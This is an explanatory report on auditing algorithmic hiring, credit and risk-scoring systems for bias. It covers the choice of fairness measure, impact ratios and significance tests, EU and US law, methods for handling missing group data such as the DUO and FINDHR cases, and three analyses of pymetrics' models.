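Critics also questioned ProPublica's methods. Some thought a score of 5 was too low a cut-off, but Chouldechova also found large gaps in error rates at a higher one. Northpointe objected to the choice of samples, but ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends them as the most complete data that suited each statistical technique. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a more serious problem in the two-year data. ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders, which inflated the base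 rates and affected precision, but not the false positive rates.

The dispute about race overshadowed a difference between the sexes. ProPublica estimated that 61% of men with a high-risk rating reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women. The same rating therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a separate version of the tool for women, but Broward County did not use it.

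### How should auditors choose?

Auditors have little agreed guidance on which measure to use. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) report that legal requirements or an organisation's habits often determine the choice, and that auditors commonly apply a single measure to several protected characteristics.

One proposal is to choose the measure according to what the decision does to people. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which defendants with high scores receive a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is then the added time multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. If a high score added 12 months, the COMPAS gap of 21 points would give Black defendants who did not reoffend sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than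 those of their white counterparts. Where a high score brings help, such as drug treatment, the worse mistake is to overlook someone who needs it, so the true positive rate matters more. This approach is harder to apply when one score has both uses. A probation officer may use it to offer treatment, for example, and a judge may use it to refuse bail.

Another proposal is to choose the measure according to how reliable the labels are. If auditors trust the record of who was qualified, they can compare error rates. If they suspect that past discrimination shaped the record, they can compare selection rates, which don't depend on it. This approach works well when a hiring tool has learned from managers who undervalued women. But the groups' true base rates may differ even when the labels are unreliable, and then even a perfect predictor would fail a test of equal selection rates. Chouldechova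 considers equal selection rates suitable for employment or university admissions, where law or policy may call for them, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

Some economists and computer scientists prefer calibrated scores with the same cut-off for everyone, so that people who pose the same risk receive the same treatment. This also tends to produce the most accurate decisions. However, a lender can discriminate with calibrated scores by ignoring information. For example, it might know every applicant's income but score people only by postcode. If 60% of applicants in a poor neighbourhood would repay, a score of 60% for all of them is calibrated, but a lender with a higher cut-off will reject reliable borrowers whom it could have identified by their income.

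Auditors could instead ask the people whom the system affects. Luo and colleagues gave 18 people without AI training about 95 minutes each to define fairness for a credit-scoring model. Participants could pick existing measures, combine them, rank them by priority or invent new ones, and set their own tolerances. They produced a wide variety of criteria, some about outcomes and others about which information the model should use. The study shows that lay people can turn their views into something measurable with researchers' help. However, the researchers had first shown them eight standard measures, which may have influenced their answers. The study doesn't explain how to settle disagreements. People may also ask for a combination that no system can achieve, such as equal precision and equal error rates when base rates differ between groups.

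Following the law usually doesn't settle the choice, because legal tests seldom name one measure and the draft European standard prEN 18283 leaves the provider to choose and justify its own. The most defensible approach is to choose a main measure according to the harm at stake, check whether the labels can support it, and publish the other measures beside it. A bank might focus on how often it rejects creditworthy applicants in each group, while also reporting selection rates. Readers who disagree with the bank's priorities can then see how those priorities affect each group. Publishing everything without naming a main measure would be worse, because both the bank and its critics could quote whichever figure suited them.

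### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is popular because auditors can calculate it from just the decisions and each person's group membership. If an employer hires 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, the ratio is 21/30, or 0.7, which is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. This rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact". A smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on only a few people.

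According to Luo and colleagues, software developers often treat this rule of thumb as a legal test and consider any ratio above 0.8 "fair under the law". But the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out three steps for a US disparate-impact claim. First, the worker must show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. The ratio is relevant mainly to the first step. A tool can be lawful with a ratio of 0.7 or unlawful with a ratio of 0.85.

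In the opinion, the Office, which is part of the US Justice Department, concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. It argues that they push employers to make decisions based on race to avoid lawsuits. It cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself unlawful discrimination. The Office still accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination.

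The opinion does not amend the civil rights statute or abolish private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the statute, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Auditors can still calculate the ratio, but the case for presenting 0.8 as a legal safe harbour was always weak and is now weaker.

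Researchers also confuse the ratio with a difference. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule as a limit of 0.2 on the gap between two selection rates. If an employer hires 10% of men and 5% of women, the gap is 0.05, which is within that limit, but the impact ratio is 0.5, which is below 0.8. The mistake always makes the test more lenient, since any gap above 0.2 also means a ratio below 0.8.

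The ratio can also hide large differences in how often groups suffer a rare harm. In the earlier welfare example, 92% of one group and 86% of another avoided an investigation, which gives a ratio of 0.93. The system passes, although people in the second group were 75% more likely to face an investigation (14% against 8%). When the harm is rare, auditors should also report the ratio of harmful outcomes.

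### Could the gap be due to chance?

An impact ratio does not show how much evidence lies behind it. The two-sample z-test addresses this by comparing the gap between two selection rates with the gap that chance would typically produce. If the rates are r₁ and r₂, the groups have n₁ and n₂ members, and r is the selection rate for both groups combined, then:

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

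Auditors conventionally call a gap statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the system really selected both groups at the same rate, chance would produce such a result about 5% of the time.

| People in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z | Four-fifths rule | z-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% and 20% | 0.40 | 1.4 | Calls for scrutiny | Not significant |
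| 1,000 | 50% and 20% | 0.40 | 14.1 | Calls for scrutiny | Significant |
| 10,000 | 50% and 48% | 0.96 | 2.8 | Passes | Significant |

The gap in the top row comes down to three people, which is weak evidence of a real difference. The gap in the bottom row is almost certainly real but may be too small to matter much. Auditors therefore need both the ratio or difference, which shows how large the gap is, and the test, which shows whether chance could explain it. The formula is unreliable for very small groups, so statisticians use exact or Bayesian methods for those.

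### Small groups and false alarms

Intersectional groups, such as disabled women over 45, are often small even when the system makes thousands of decisions, so a fixed threshold produces many false alarms. Suppose a tool forwards 30% of applicants from every group in the long run. In a group of 20, it will by chance forward four or fewer people about one time in four, which puts the group's rate below four-fifths of 30%. With ten such groups, the chance that at least one looks disadvantaged is about 93%. Comparing each group with the one selected most often makes false alarms more likely, because the highest rate among many small groups is probably partly due to chance.

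Significance tests reduce false alarms but can miss real gaps when samples are small. If a tool forwards 30% of men and 20% of women, a z-test on 50 people of each sex detects the difference only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five takes roughly 300 people of each sex.

Ferrara and colleagues use different tests for large and small groups. They count the people selected and rejected, inside the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a test much like the z-test. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which initially treats all possible selection rates as equally plausible, then uses the observed counts to update how plausible each rate is. From the result, they simulate thousands of values for the gap between the two rates, and they report a violation if the middle 95% of those values excludes zero.

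A small group may provide too little evidence for any method to detect a disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how extreme a result must be before their test detects one. If a system rejects 30% of people overall, the test detects a disadvantage in a group of 10 only when at least 6 are rejected. If the system rejects half of everyone, at least 9 of the 10 must be rejected. If it rejects 90%, as an employer might when it interviews one applicant in ten, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. A fair system would reject all 35 by chance about 2.5% of the time, which is the most that a 5% test allows in each direction.

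Some researchers instead multiply each gap by the group's share of the population, so that tiny groups do not dominate the results. A 30-point gap for a group that makes up 1% of applicants then counts for less than a 1-point gap for a group that makes up half. This may suit a company looking for the problem that affects the most people, but it gives little protection to small minorities.

### Correcting for many tests

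The number of tests grows quickly when auditors combine characteristics. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and two categories of disability make 80 intersectional groups. Checking five measures for each takes 400 tests, and about 20 would be significant at the 5% level by chance if the system treated everyone alike. Even with only 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

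The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result is significant only if chance would produce it no more than 0.25% of the time, which means z must exceed about 3.02. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. But the real two-point gap between groups of 10,000 people each, with a z of 2.8, would no longer be significant.

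The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It aims to limit the average share of false alarms among the gaps that auditors report to a chosen level, such as 5%. For each test, auditors calculate a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, and rank the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 tests and a 5% level, they compare the smallest with 0.0025, the second with 0.005, the third with 0.0075 and so on. They then find the last p-value that is within its limit, and report that result and every one ranked before it. Suppose the smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni would report one gap, while Benjamini–Hochberg would report four.

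The stricter correction suits an audit that could lead to a public accusation, and the looser one suits an internal search for problems that staff will investigate further. With either correction, auditors can keep more power to detect real gaps by naming a few main comparisons in advance and treating the others as leads to check on new data. They can also combine several months of decisions if the system did not change during that time. If an audit includes only 15 disabled women over 45 and finds no significant gap, the auditors should report that there were too few people to tell, because "no bias found" would imply that they had evidence of fairness.

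## How can an audit compare groups when nobody recorded who belongs to them?

Auditors who have no record of people's sex, ethnic origin or disability can ask people directly, infer these traits from names or addresses, get group totals from a statistics office, or calculate with answers that stay encrypted. Each method can distort the measured gap between groups. Missing group data is a common problem. Researchers had to deal with missing data on race or sex when they studied pymetrics, and again with data from Barcelona.

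### Why the records are missing

In Europe, data protection law is one reason organisations don't record who belongs to which group. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation as "special categories" and prohibits organisations from processing them unless an exception applies. Data on disability usually count as health data. Sex and age are not special categories, as Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues point out in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). But the GDPR also requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, and a supermarket, for example, doesn't need to record a cashier's sex to hire her.

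Even when an organisation asks people which groups they belong to, many leave the question blank. Job applicants may suspect that the answer will count against them. Some companies avoid asking because applicants might find the question intrusive.

A system can discriminate by a characteristic it never receives, although other organisations leave out group data on purpose because they believe it cannot. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency DUO used a simple formula to decide which students might be claiming a grant improperly. The formula used only a student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' home, yet it put students with a non-European migration background at a disadvantage. The same problem occurs in rules that involve no software. The EU's Court of Justice found that a Spanish pension rule for part-time workers discriminated indirectly against women,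 who made up more than 80% of those workers. Leaving out group data also makes such effects harder to detect.

### What EU law allows

The GDPR lets an organisation process special categories of data if people give explicit consent, but they must be free to refuse. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR, considers such freedom unlikely when one side has much more power than the other. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) concludes that employers generally cannot rely on job applicants' consent to process this data for fairness monitoring.

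The AI Act contains a separate exception for detecting and correcting bias. The 2026 amendments, in force since 27 July according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it from providers of high-risk systems to all other providers and deployers. The European Commission had proposed allowing processing data for this purpose when "necessary", according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament and the member states raised the standard to "strictly necessary", which the EU's data protection authorities had also recommended, according to the National Law Review.

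The text the European Union adopted sets six conditions. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit re-use of the data and protect them with up-to-date security measures, restrict and document access, and not share them with other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and record why it needed them.

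Two of these conditions make auditing harder. The ban on access by other parties appears to stop a company from handing its records of ethnic origin to an outside auditor. Because the data must be deleted, an auditor who returns a year later to check whether a correction has lasted may have to collect it again. The amendments also state that the exception does not oblige deployers to look for bias.

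It is less clear whether the exception covers monitoring after launch. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use, but their permission to process sensitive data refers to checks of training, validation and testing data. The Act defines testing data as data for checks before a system reaches the market (the consolidated text is in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). He and colleagues therefore argue that a provider who wants to monitor outputs must rely on the GDPR alone. Commenting on the proposed amendments, they expected the same limit to apply to deployers. However, the adopted paragraph on deployers does not mention data sets, and it stresses cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, which mostly happens in use. A supermarket chain that uses a CV-screening tool may therefore have a clearer right to check it for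 ethnic bias than the firm that sold it.

These rules may change again. Rudl (2026) reports in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage that EU governments agreed in October 2026 on their position on a separate proposal to amend data protection law.

### Asking people

A voluntary questionnaire lets people describe themselves, which is useful for characteristics that outsiders often guess wrongly, such as disability. The main difficulty is that people who answer may differ from those who do not.

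Suppose an employer selects 600 of 1,000 applicants from a majority group and 400 of 1,000 from a minority group, then asks everyone about their ethnic origin. Among majority applicants, 60% of both the selected and the rejected answer. Among minority applicants, 70% of the selected answer but only 35% of the rejected, who have less reason to trust the employer. The minority respondents are therefore 280 selected and 210 rejected applicants, a selection rate of 57%, so the survey shows a gap of 3 percentage points when the true gap is 20.

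Statisticians can give extra weight to answers from the kinds of people who responded less often. This works if the response rate depends on something the employer has recorded, such as education. It would not help here, because the response rate depends on ethnic origin itself, which is unknown for everyone who did not answer. He and colleagues consider this situation likely in practice and the hardest to correct.

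Auditors can instead report the full range of gaps that the missing answers allow. Suppose 700 of 1,000 applicants state their sex. The employer selected 160 of the 400 men and 90 of the 300 women who answered, along with 100 of the 300 people who did not. If those 100 were all men and the 200 rejected were all women, the selection rates would be 52% for men and 18% for women. If the 100 were all women and the 200 all men, the rates would be 27% for men and 48% for women. This range requires no guesses about the missing answers, but it does not show which sex is at a disadvantage.

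### Inferring groups from names and addresses

Auditors can also infer a person's group from a proxy. A first name often indicates sex, and a surname or neighbourhood can suggest ethnic origin. This method needs no cooperation from applicants, but it puts some people in the wrong group.

Suppose again that an employer selects 60% of 1,000 majority applicants and 40% of 1,000 minority applicants. An auditor infers each applicant's group from their surname and misclassifies a random 20% of each group. The group labelled "majority" then contains 800 majority applicants, of whom 480 were selected, and 200 minority applicants, of whom 80 were selected, so its selection rate is 56%. The group labelled "minority" has 320 + 120 = 440 selected applicants out of 1,000, or 44%. The auditor therefore measures a gap of 12 percentage points when the true gap is 20.

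If the two groups are equally large and a random share e of each is in the wrong one, then:

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

Random errors in a proxy for group membership shrink the measured gap between two groups. If 20% of the people the proxy assigns to each group belong to the other, a true gap of 20 points is measured as 12. At 50%, the proxy is no better than a coin toss and the measured gap is zero. Random errors can also let a system pass the four-fifths rule when it should fail. If the true selection rates were 60% and 45%, the impact ratio would be 0.75, but an auditor using a proxy with a 20% error rate would measure 57% and 48%, a ratio of 0.84.

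The effect is stronger when one group is small. If there were 1,000 minority applicants and 9,000 majority applicants, the same error rate would produce a "minority" group with 1,800 majority applicants and only 800 minority applicants. The measured gap would fall to less than 6 points.

An auditor who knows the error rate can correct the measured gap. In the first example, dividing 12 by 0.6 recovers the 20-point gap. Using probabilities instead can make the error worse. An auditor might count someone with a typical minority surname as 0.8 of a minority applicant and 0.2 of a majority applicant. In the same example, this would shrink the measured gap further, to about 7 points, because it treats everyone with the same kind of surname as equally likely to be selected, whatever their real group.

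Real errors are rarely random, because names and addresses are related to how people fare. Suppose the auditor infers each applicant's group from their neighbourhood. The 200 minority applicants whom this method misclassifies live in mostly majority areas, which are richer, and the employer selects 60% of them but only 35% of the other 800. The 200 misclassified majority applicants live in poorer areas, and the employer selects 40% of them but 65% of the rest. The true rates are still 60% for the majority and 40% for the minority, but the measured gap is 28 points instead of 20, because it includes some of the difference between rich and poor areas.

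Surnames can have the opposite effect. Many British people of Caribbean descent have English surnames, so a surname list would classify them as part of the white majority. Suppose the 200 misclassified minority applicants all belong to this group, and the employer selects 20% of them but 45% of the other 800. Even if the errors in the majority are random, the measured gap falls to 4 points.

| How the 20% errors arise | Measured rate, majority | Measured rate, minority | Measured gap |
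|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| At random | 56% | 44% | 12 points |
| Neighbourhood, as above | 64% | 36% | 28 points |
| Surname, as above | 52% | 48% | 4 points |

The last three rows have the same error rate, so an auditor who knows only that accuracy is 80% can't tell how to correct the gap, or even in which direction. The auditor also needs a sample of people who stated their own group, to check whether the misclassified ones fared differently. Inference also raises a privacy problem, because it attaches a guess about ethnic origin to people who never agreed to disclose theirs.

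### Linking records to official statistics

A national statistics office may already hold information about the people a system has scored. It can match the system's results to that information and release only totals for each group, so the auditors never learn an individual's origin. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit used such totals in its 2023 audit of DUO.

DUO wanted to find students who claimed the higher grant for living away from their parents but did not live at the address they had given. Its formula scored students from 0 to 180, with more points for those who were younger, were in vocational education or had given an address near their parents' home. DUO sorted the scores into risk categories and treated the top two as high risk. Its staff then followed written instructions to decide whom to investigate. More than 350,000 students received a score over the years.

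Statistics Netherlands supplied totals by country of birth and country of origin. The auditors compared the share of students rated high risk among those with a Dutch or European background and those with a non-European background. Holstege and colleagues chose this measure, equal selection rates, because indirect discrimination under European law concerns a rule's adverse effect on a group. The Dutch government accepted that the gap amounted to indirect discrimination. In 2024 the education minister apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

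Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, then tested whether they could have found the problem without the official data. They used records of 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019. Their software starts with all the students in one cluster. It picks the cluster in which the chosen measure of bias varies most, splits it into two clusters of similar students, and repeats this a set number of times. A search for the most unusual cluster will always find one, even if only by chance, so the researchers formed the clusters with one part of the data, tested them on another and applied the Bonferroni correction.

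Students in the cluster with the highest bias were more often in vocational education, lived near their parents and were more often aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. This matched the groups found to be at a disadvantage in the official totals. However, DUO's formula gave extra points for vocational education and for living near one's parents, so the clustering results partly reflected the formula itself. The researchers needed the official totals to connect this pattern with migration background. Clustering can help auditors decide where to look, but Holstege and colleagues recommend it only as a starting point for experts.

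Linked statistics avoid both non-response and guesses from surnames, but few private auditors can obtain them. They also cover only what the state records. Auditors can learn little from country of birth about the ethnic origin of someone whose grandparents immigrated, and a population register may not include religion or sexual orientation. If the statistics office releases only fixed totals, auditors cannot later examine an intersectional group that they did not request.

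### Calculating with data that nobody can read

A trusted third party, such as a research centre or non-profit, can collect sensitive data so that the employer never sees them. But holding everyone's answers makes the third party an attractive target for hackers. A cryptographic method called multi-party computation reduces this risk by letting several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing one another their own. The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses it to measure pay gaps by sex and race.

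He and colleagues designed a version for hiring within FINDHR, an EU-funded research project. The team included computer scientists, lawyers and staff of InfoJobs, a Spanish job platform. The lawyers set the conditions for valid consent. The third party must be independent of the employer, the employer must take no part in collecting the data, and applicants must be free to refuse. The third party should also question applicants only after they know the result, and use their answers only to monitor fairness.

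The company had different concerns. It wanted no direct access to sensitive data, results recruiters could understand, and software its engineers could install and maintain. It also wanted guidance on how many applicants a reliable comparison needs, and records it could show regulators.

Under the protocol, the job platform first sends an applicant to the third party's website with a pseudonymous code that will later link her answer to her application. There she can state her sex, ethnic origin or other characteristics, or decline. The third party turns her answer into a number. If she declines, it enters a dummy value, so the employer cannot tell who took part.

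The third party then uses a random number to split the coded answer into two "shares". If a woman is coded as 1 and the random number is 7, the employer receives 8 and the third party keeps −7. The shares add up to 1, but neither share alone reveals the answer. (Real systems draw the random number from a very large range.) The third party then deletes the original answer.

A simplified example shows how the two sides can count women without identifying any. Suppose three applicants all answer, a woman is coded as 1 and a man as 0, and the applicants' codes are 1, 0 and 1. The random numbers are 7, 12 and 4. The employer holds 8, 12 and 5, which add up to 25. The third party holds −7, −12 and −4, which add up to −23. They exchange only these totals, which add up to 2, the number of women. The full protocol also checks whether each person belongs to a given group, with the data still encrypted,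 and removes the dummy values. It then combines the result with data the employer already has, such as who got an interview. The protocol reveals only group results, such as the share of women interviewed.

Before anyone sees these results, the software adds confidence intervals and can adjust for people who declined. It can average results by counting either every applicant equally or every department equally, because a large neutral department can hide several small ones that disadvantage a group. A dashboard then shows the figures over time and warns users when a gap exceeds a limit the company has set. The team treats a warning as a reason to investigate, since EU law has no fixed threshold for discrimination.

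The protocol protects people only if the employer and the third party follow the rules and do not pool their shares, because together they could reconstruct every answer. The third party sees each answer briefly before splitting it, so applicants have to trust it to delete the original. Published results can also expose people in very small groups. If only one applicant reports a disability, a published interview rate of 0% for disabled applicants reveals that the employer did not interview that person.

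The paper is inconsistent about when applicants deal with the third party. In its legal section, the third party asks for consent after the hiring result, but in its workflow, applicants go to the third party after they submit an application. Asking after the result removes the fear that an answer could affect the decision, but rejected applicants may then be less willing to help. He and colleagues leave this question to future research.

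InfoJobs tested the software on 1,778,532 applications that 687,638 people submitted for 8,429 job offers between January and June 2024. The calculations took about 46 minutes. In a separate test on invented data, the encrypted and ordinary calculations gave practically identical results. The method is therefore fast and accurate enough for a large platform to use regularly. But InfoJobs simulated the third party itself and used only age and gender, which some users had already provided, so the test did not show whether the consent procedure works or whether people would disclose their ethnic origin.

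Encryption also doesn't settle how to measure bias. To compare true positive rates, a company needs to know which applicants were qualified. Nobody can judge hundreds of thousands of applicants by hand, so the company would have to rely on a matching algorithm, which may itself be biased. The team found it harder to make sure that users interpreted the results correctly than to calculate them.

### Would job seekers share their data?

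He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, surveyed 833 job seekers in European countries where the GDPR applies and analysed 795 responses. Because the first participants were mostly white, the researchers recruited 300 more from other ethnic groups. In the final sample, 60% were white and 74% had been to university.

Participants first read an illustrated explanation of biased hiring systems and multi-party computation, and had to pass a short quiz. They then completed five tasks, in each of which they chose between two versions of a data-sharing scheme or rejected both. They also ranked the features of a scheme by importance and rated each option. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (least acceptable) to 100 (most acceptable), so a score of 80 does not mean that 80% of people would share their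 data.

| Feature | Option and mean score | Alternative and mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Anonymised and encrypted: 76 | The same, with the data split between parties: 86 |
| Who stores the data | Commercial company: 57 | Research centre: 77 |
| Who monitors fairness | Developer of the hiring system: 64 | Auditing agency or regulator: 74 |
| Payment | None: 40 | $5 gift card: 80 |
| Data collected | Demographic data only: 67 | Also qualifications and hiring decisions: 75 |
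| Use of the data | To evaluate the system: 72 | To evaluate and develop it: 79 |

When people ranked the features directly, they put the method of privacy protection first and payment last, but payment influenced them most when they chose between complete schemes. They also preferred schemes that collected more data and used it more widely, perhaps because they expected such schemes to do more for fairness. But the consent in the FINDHR protocol covers only monitoring, so an organisation could not simply act on that preference.

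Payment could also distort the sample. The $5 gift card appealed more to men than to others, and more to people under 45 than to older people. Too large a payment could pressure people who need the money, which would undermine the free consent the scheme depends on.

Non-white participants were more willing than white ones to accept a scheme with only basic protection (scores of 80 and 74). That is encouraging for audits of ethnic bias, which need answers from minorities. But nobody in the survey had to give sensitive data to a real third party after a real rejection. The participants had also signed up to a website that pays people to answer questions, so they may be more willing to share information than job seekers in general.

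## What do a deployed system's own records reveal?

Auditors can use a deployed system's own records to work out how often each group received the favourable decision, which jobs or districts show a gap, and at what stage of the process the gap first appears. The records rarely show whether the people the system rejected deserved to be rejected.

Auditors first have to decide how finely to divide the records, because an overall average can hide a gap between groups. Suppose an employer uses one tool for two kinds of job, and equal numbers of people from groups X and Y apply for each.

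| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63, against Y |
| Finance jobs | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.40, against X |
| All jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Y applicants are at a clear disadvantage in the warehouse and X applicants in finance, and both gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The overall rates don't show these gaps, because the tool selects 50% of each group. An X applicant who wants to work in finance doesn't benefit from the high selection rate for X in the warehouse.

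Dividing the records can also make a gap disappear, as in the earlier example of women who applied mostly for office jobs that few people of either sex got. Auditors therefore need both the overall figures and those for each subset.

### Three analyses of one hiring company

Researchers have examined the hiring company pymetrics in three ways and reached different conclusions. Applicants for jobs with its clients play 12 or 16 online games, which the company designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of people chosen at random from its database. The model then recommends applicants whose results resemble the employees'.

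*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022. These cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. On average, the models did not recommend 42% of applications. The researchers treat this as rejection because each position drew an average of 2,404 applications, so recruiters were unlikely to look at those the models had not recommended.

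Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. No racial group had an overall ratio below 0.8. The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted a result as adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| Group | Overall selection rate | Positions tested | With adverse impact, before correction | With adverse impact, after correction | Share of the group's applications sent to the positions in the previous column |
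|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Counting positions understates how many people were affected. The positions with adverse impact against Black applicants made up 10.6% of those tested but received 25.9% of the applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the group with the highest selection rate, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

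The figures were even worse for Black women, who sent 43.8% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against them. This comparison is stricter because its baseline is the most selected combination of race and sex. Only 17 positions had adverse impact against women as a whole.

Grouping the positions by occupation hid most of these gaps. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Those ratios come from 8 and 10 positions, respectively.

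The Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests removed 54 of the 136 positions for Black applicants and 40 of the 46 for Hispanic applicants. The corrected figures are a better guide to how common the problem was across the company's clients. But a regulator investigating one employer runs far fewer tests, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement.

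About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, partly because each employer decides whether pymetrics may ask. The researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. They therefore expect that they missed some positions with adverse impact and some of the people affected. They are probably right, although missing answers could also push the ratio for a single position up or down. Applicants' results are unlikely to have affected whether they stated their race, because pymetrics asks straight after the games, before they could know how they did.

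Pymetrics' own researchers had reported better results from 60 models that the company built for 26 North American employers in 2019 and 2020 and used to score about 400,000 candidates. On a weighted average across the models, Black candidates were selected at 93% of the rate for white candidates, Hispanic candidates at 97% of the rate for white candidates, and women at 98% of the rate for men. The researchers concluded that building a model to reduce disparate impact works in practice.

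An average cannot show that it worked for every model. The ratios for Black candidates had a standard deviation of 0.10, so if they followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have had a ratio below 0.8. The company's results may have contained much the same problem the later study found.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports the third analysis, the audit that pymetrics paid for. In 2020, the researchers examined the code behind seven completed models. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tests it on past players, typically more than 10,000, with equal shares from each sex and racial group. The model must have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 on this test.

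The auditors confirmed that the code ran this test correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also supplied deliberately skewed data on current employees but could not get a biased model past the test. The software did not stop a data scientist from skipping the test, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a colleague, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. They concluded that the company had passed the audit. By agreement, they did not examine intersectional groups, and they did not audit the company's yearly checks on models already in use.

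| | Evidence | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-funded audit (2021) | Code for seven models, and data for one of them | Groups of past players, before release | The fairness test worked as described |
| Company's own analysis | About 400,000 candidates scored by 60 models | Black and Hispanic candidates with white ones, and women with men, averaged across models | Average ratios of 0.93 to 0.98 |
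| Independent study (2026) | About 4.2 million applications | Each racial group with the most selected one, position by position | Adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions tested |

All three results can be correct. A model can pass the test before release and fail in use because the applicants for a particular job differ from the test group. Suppose a model recommends people who play quickly. If half of the Black players and half of the white players in the test group are quick, the ratio is 1. If 40% of Black applicants and 55% of white applicants for a certain job are quick, the same model's ratio falls to 0.73. Wilson and colleagues recognised this risk and noted that pymetrics said it retested its models on real applicants and replaced any that failed.

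The ratio also depends on the comparison group. Suppose a model recommends 60% of Hispanic applicants, 55% of white applicants and 46% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.84 if auditors use white applicants as the comparison group, as the company did, but 0.77 if they use Hispanic applicants, the group recommended most often.

The analysis by position is the most useful of the three for applicants, because they apply for particular jobs. US guidelines also apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately, although the official example for New York City's audit law appears to merge data from several employers. None of the analyses shows whether the recommended applicants would have done the job better than the others, so an employer might be able to justify some of the gaps.

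### Repeated rejection

Bommasani and colleagues could also follow applicants across employers, which a single employer cannot do. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had rejected 42% of its applicants at random, the figure would have been about 3%. Using each position's own rejection rate for a more exact calculation, the researchers found that repeated rejection was more common than would be expected by chance, however many applications people made. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, or about 20 people, received no recommendation.

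One likely cause is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days. Some employers also share a model, so an applicant whose results are reused receives exactly the same score when applying to another employer with that model. The researchers found 42 models that served more than one employer.

Some applicants would be rejected repeatedly even without any software, because a weak candidate may be weak everywhere. The researchers tried to rule out this explanation with data from an earlier experiment, in which economists sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejection there was about as common as chance would predict. But the economists had made the CVs equally appealing, so the companies had no weak candidates to agree about, which makes the comparison less convincing.

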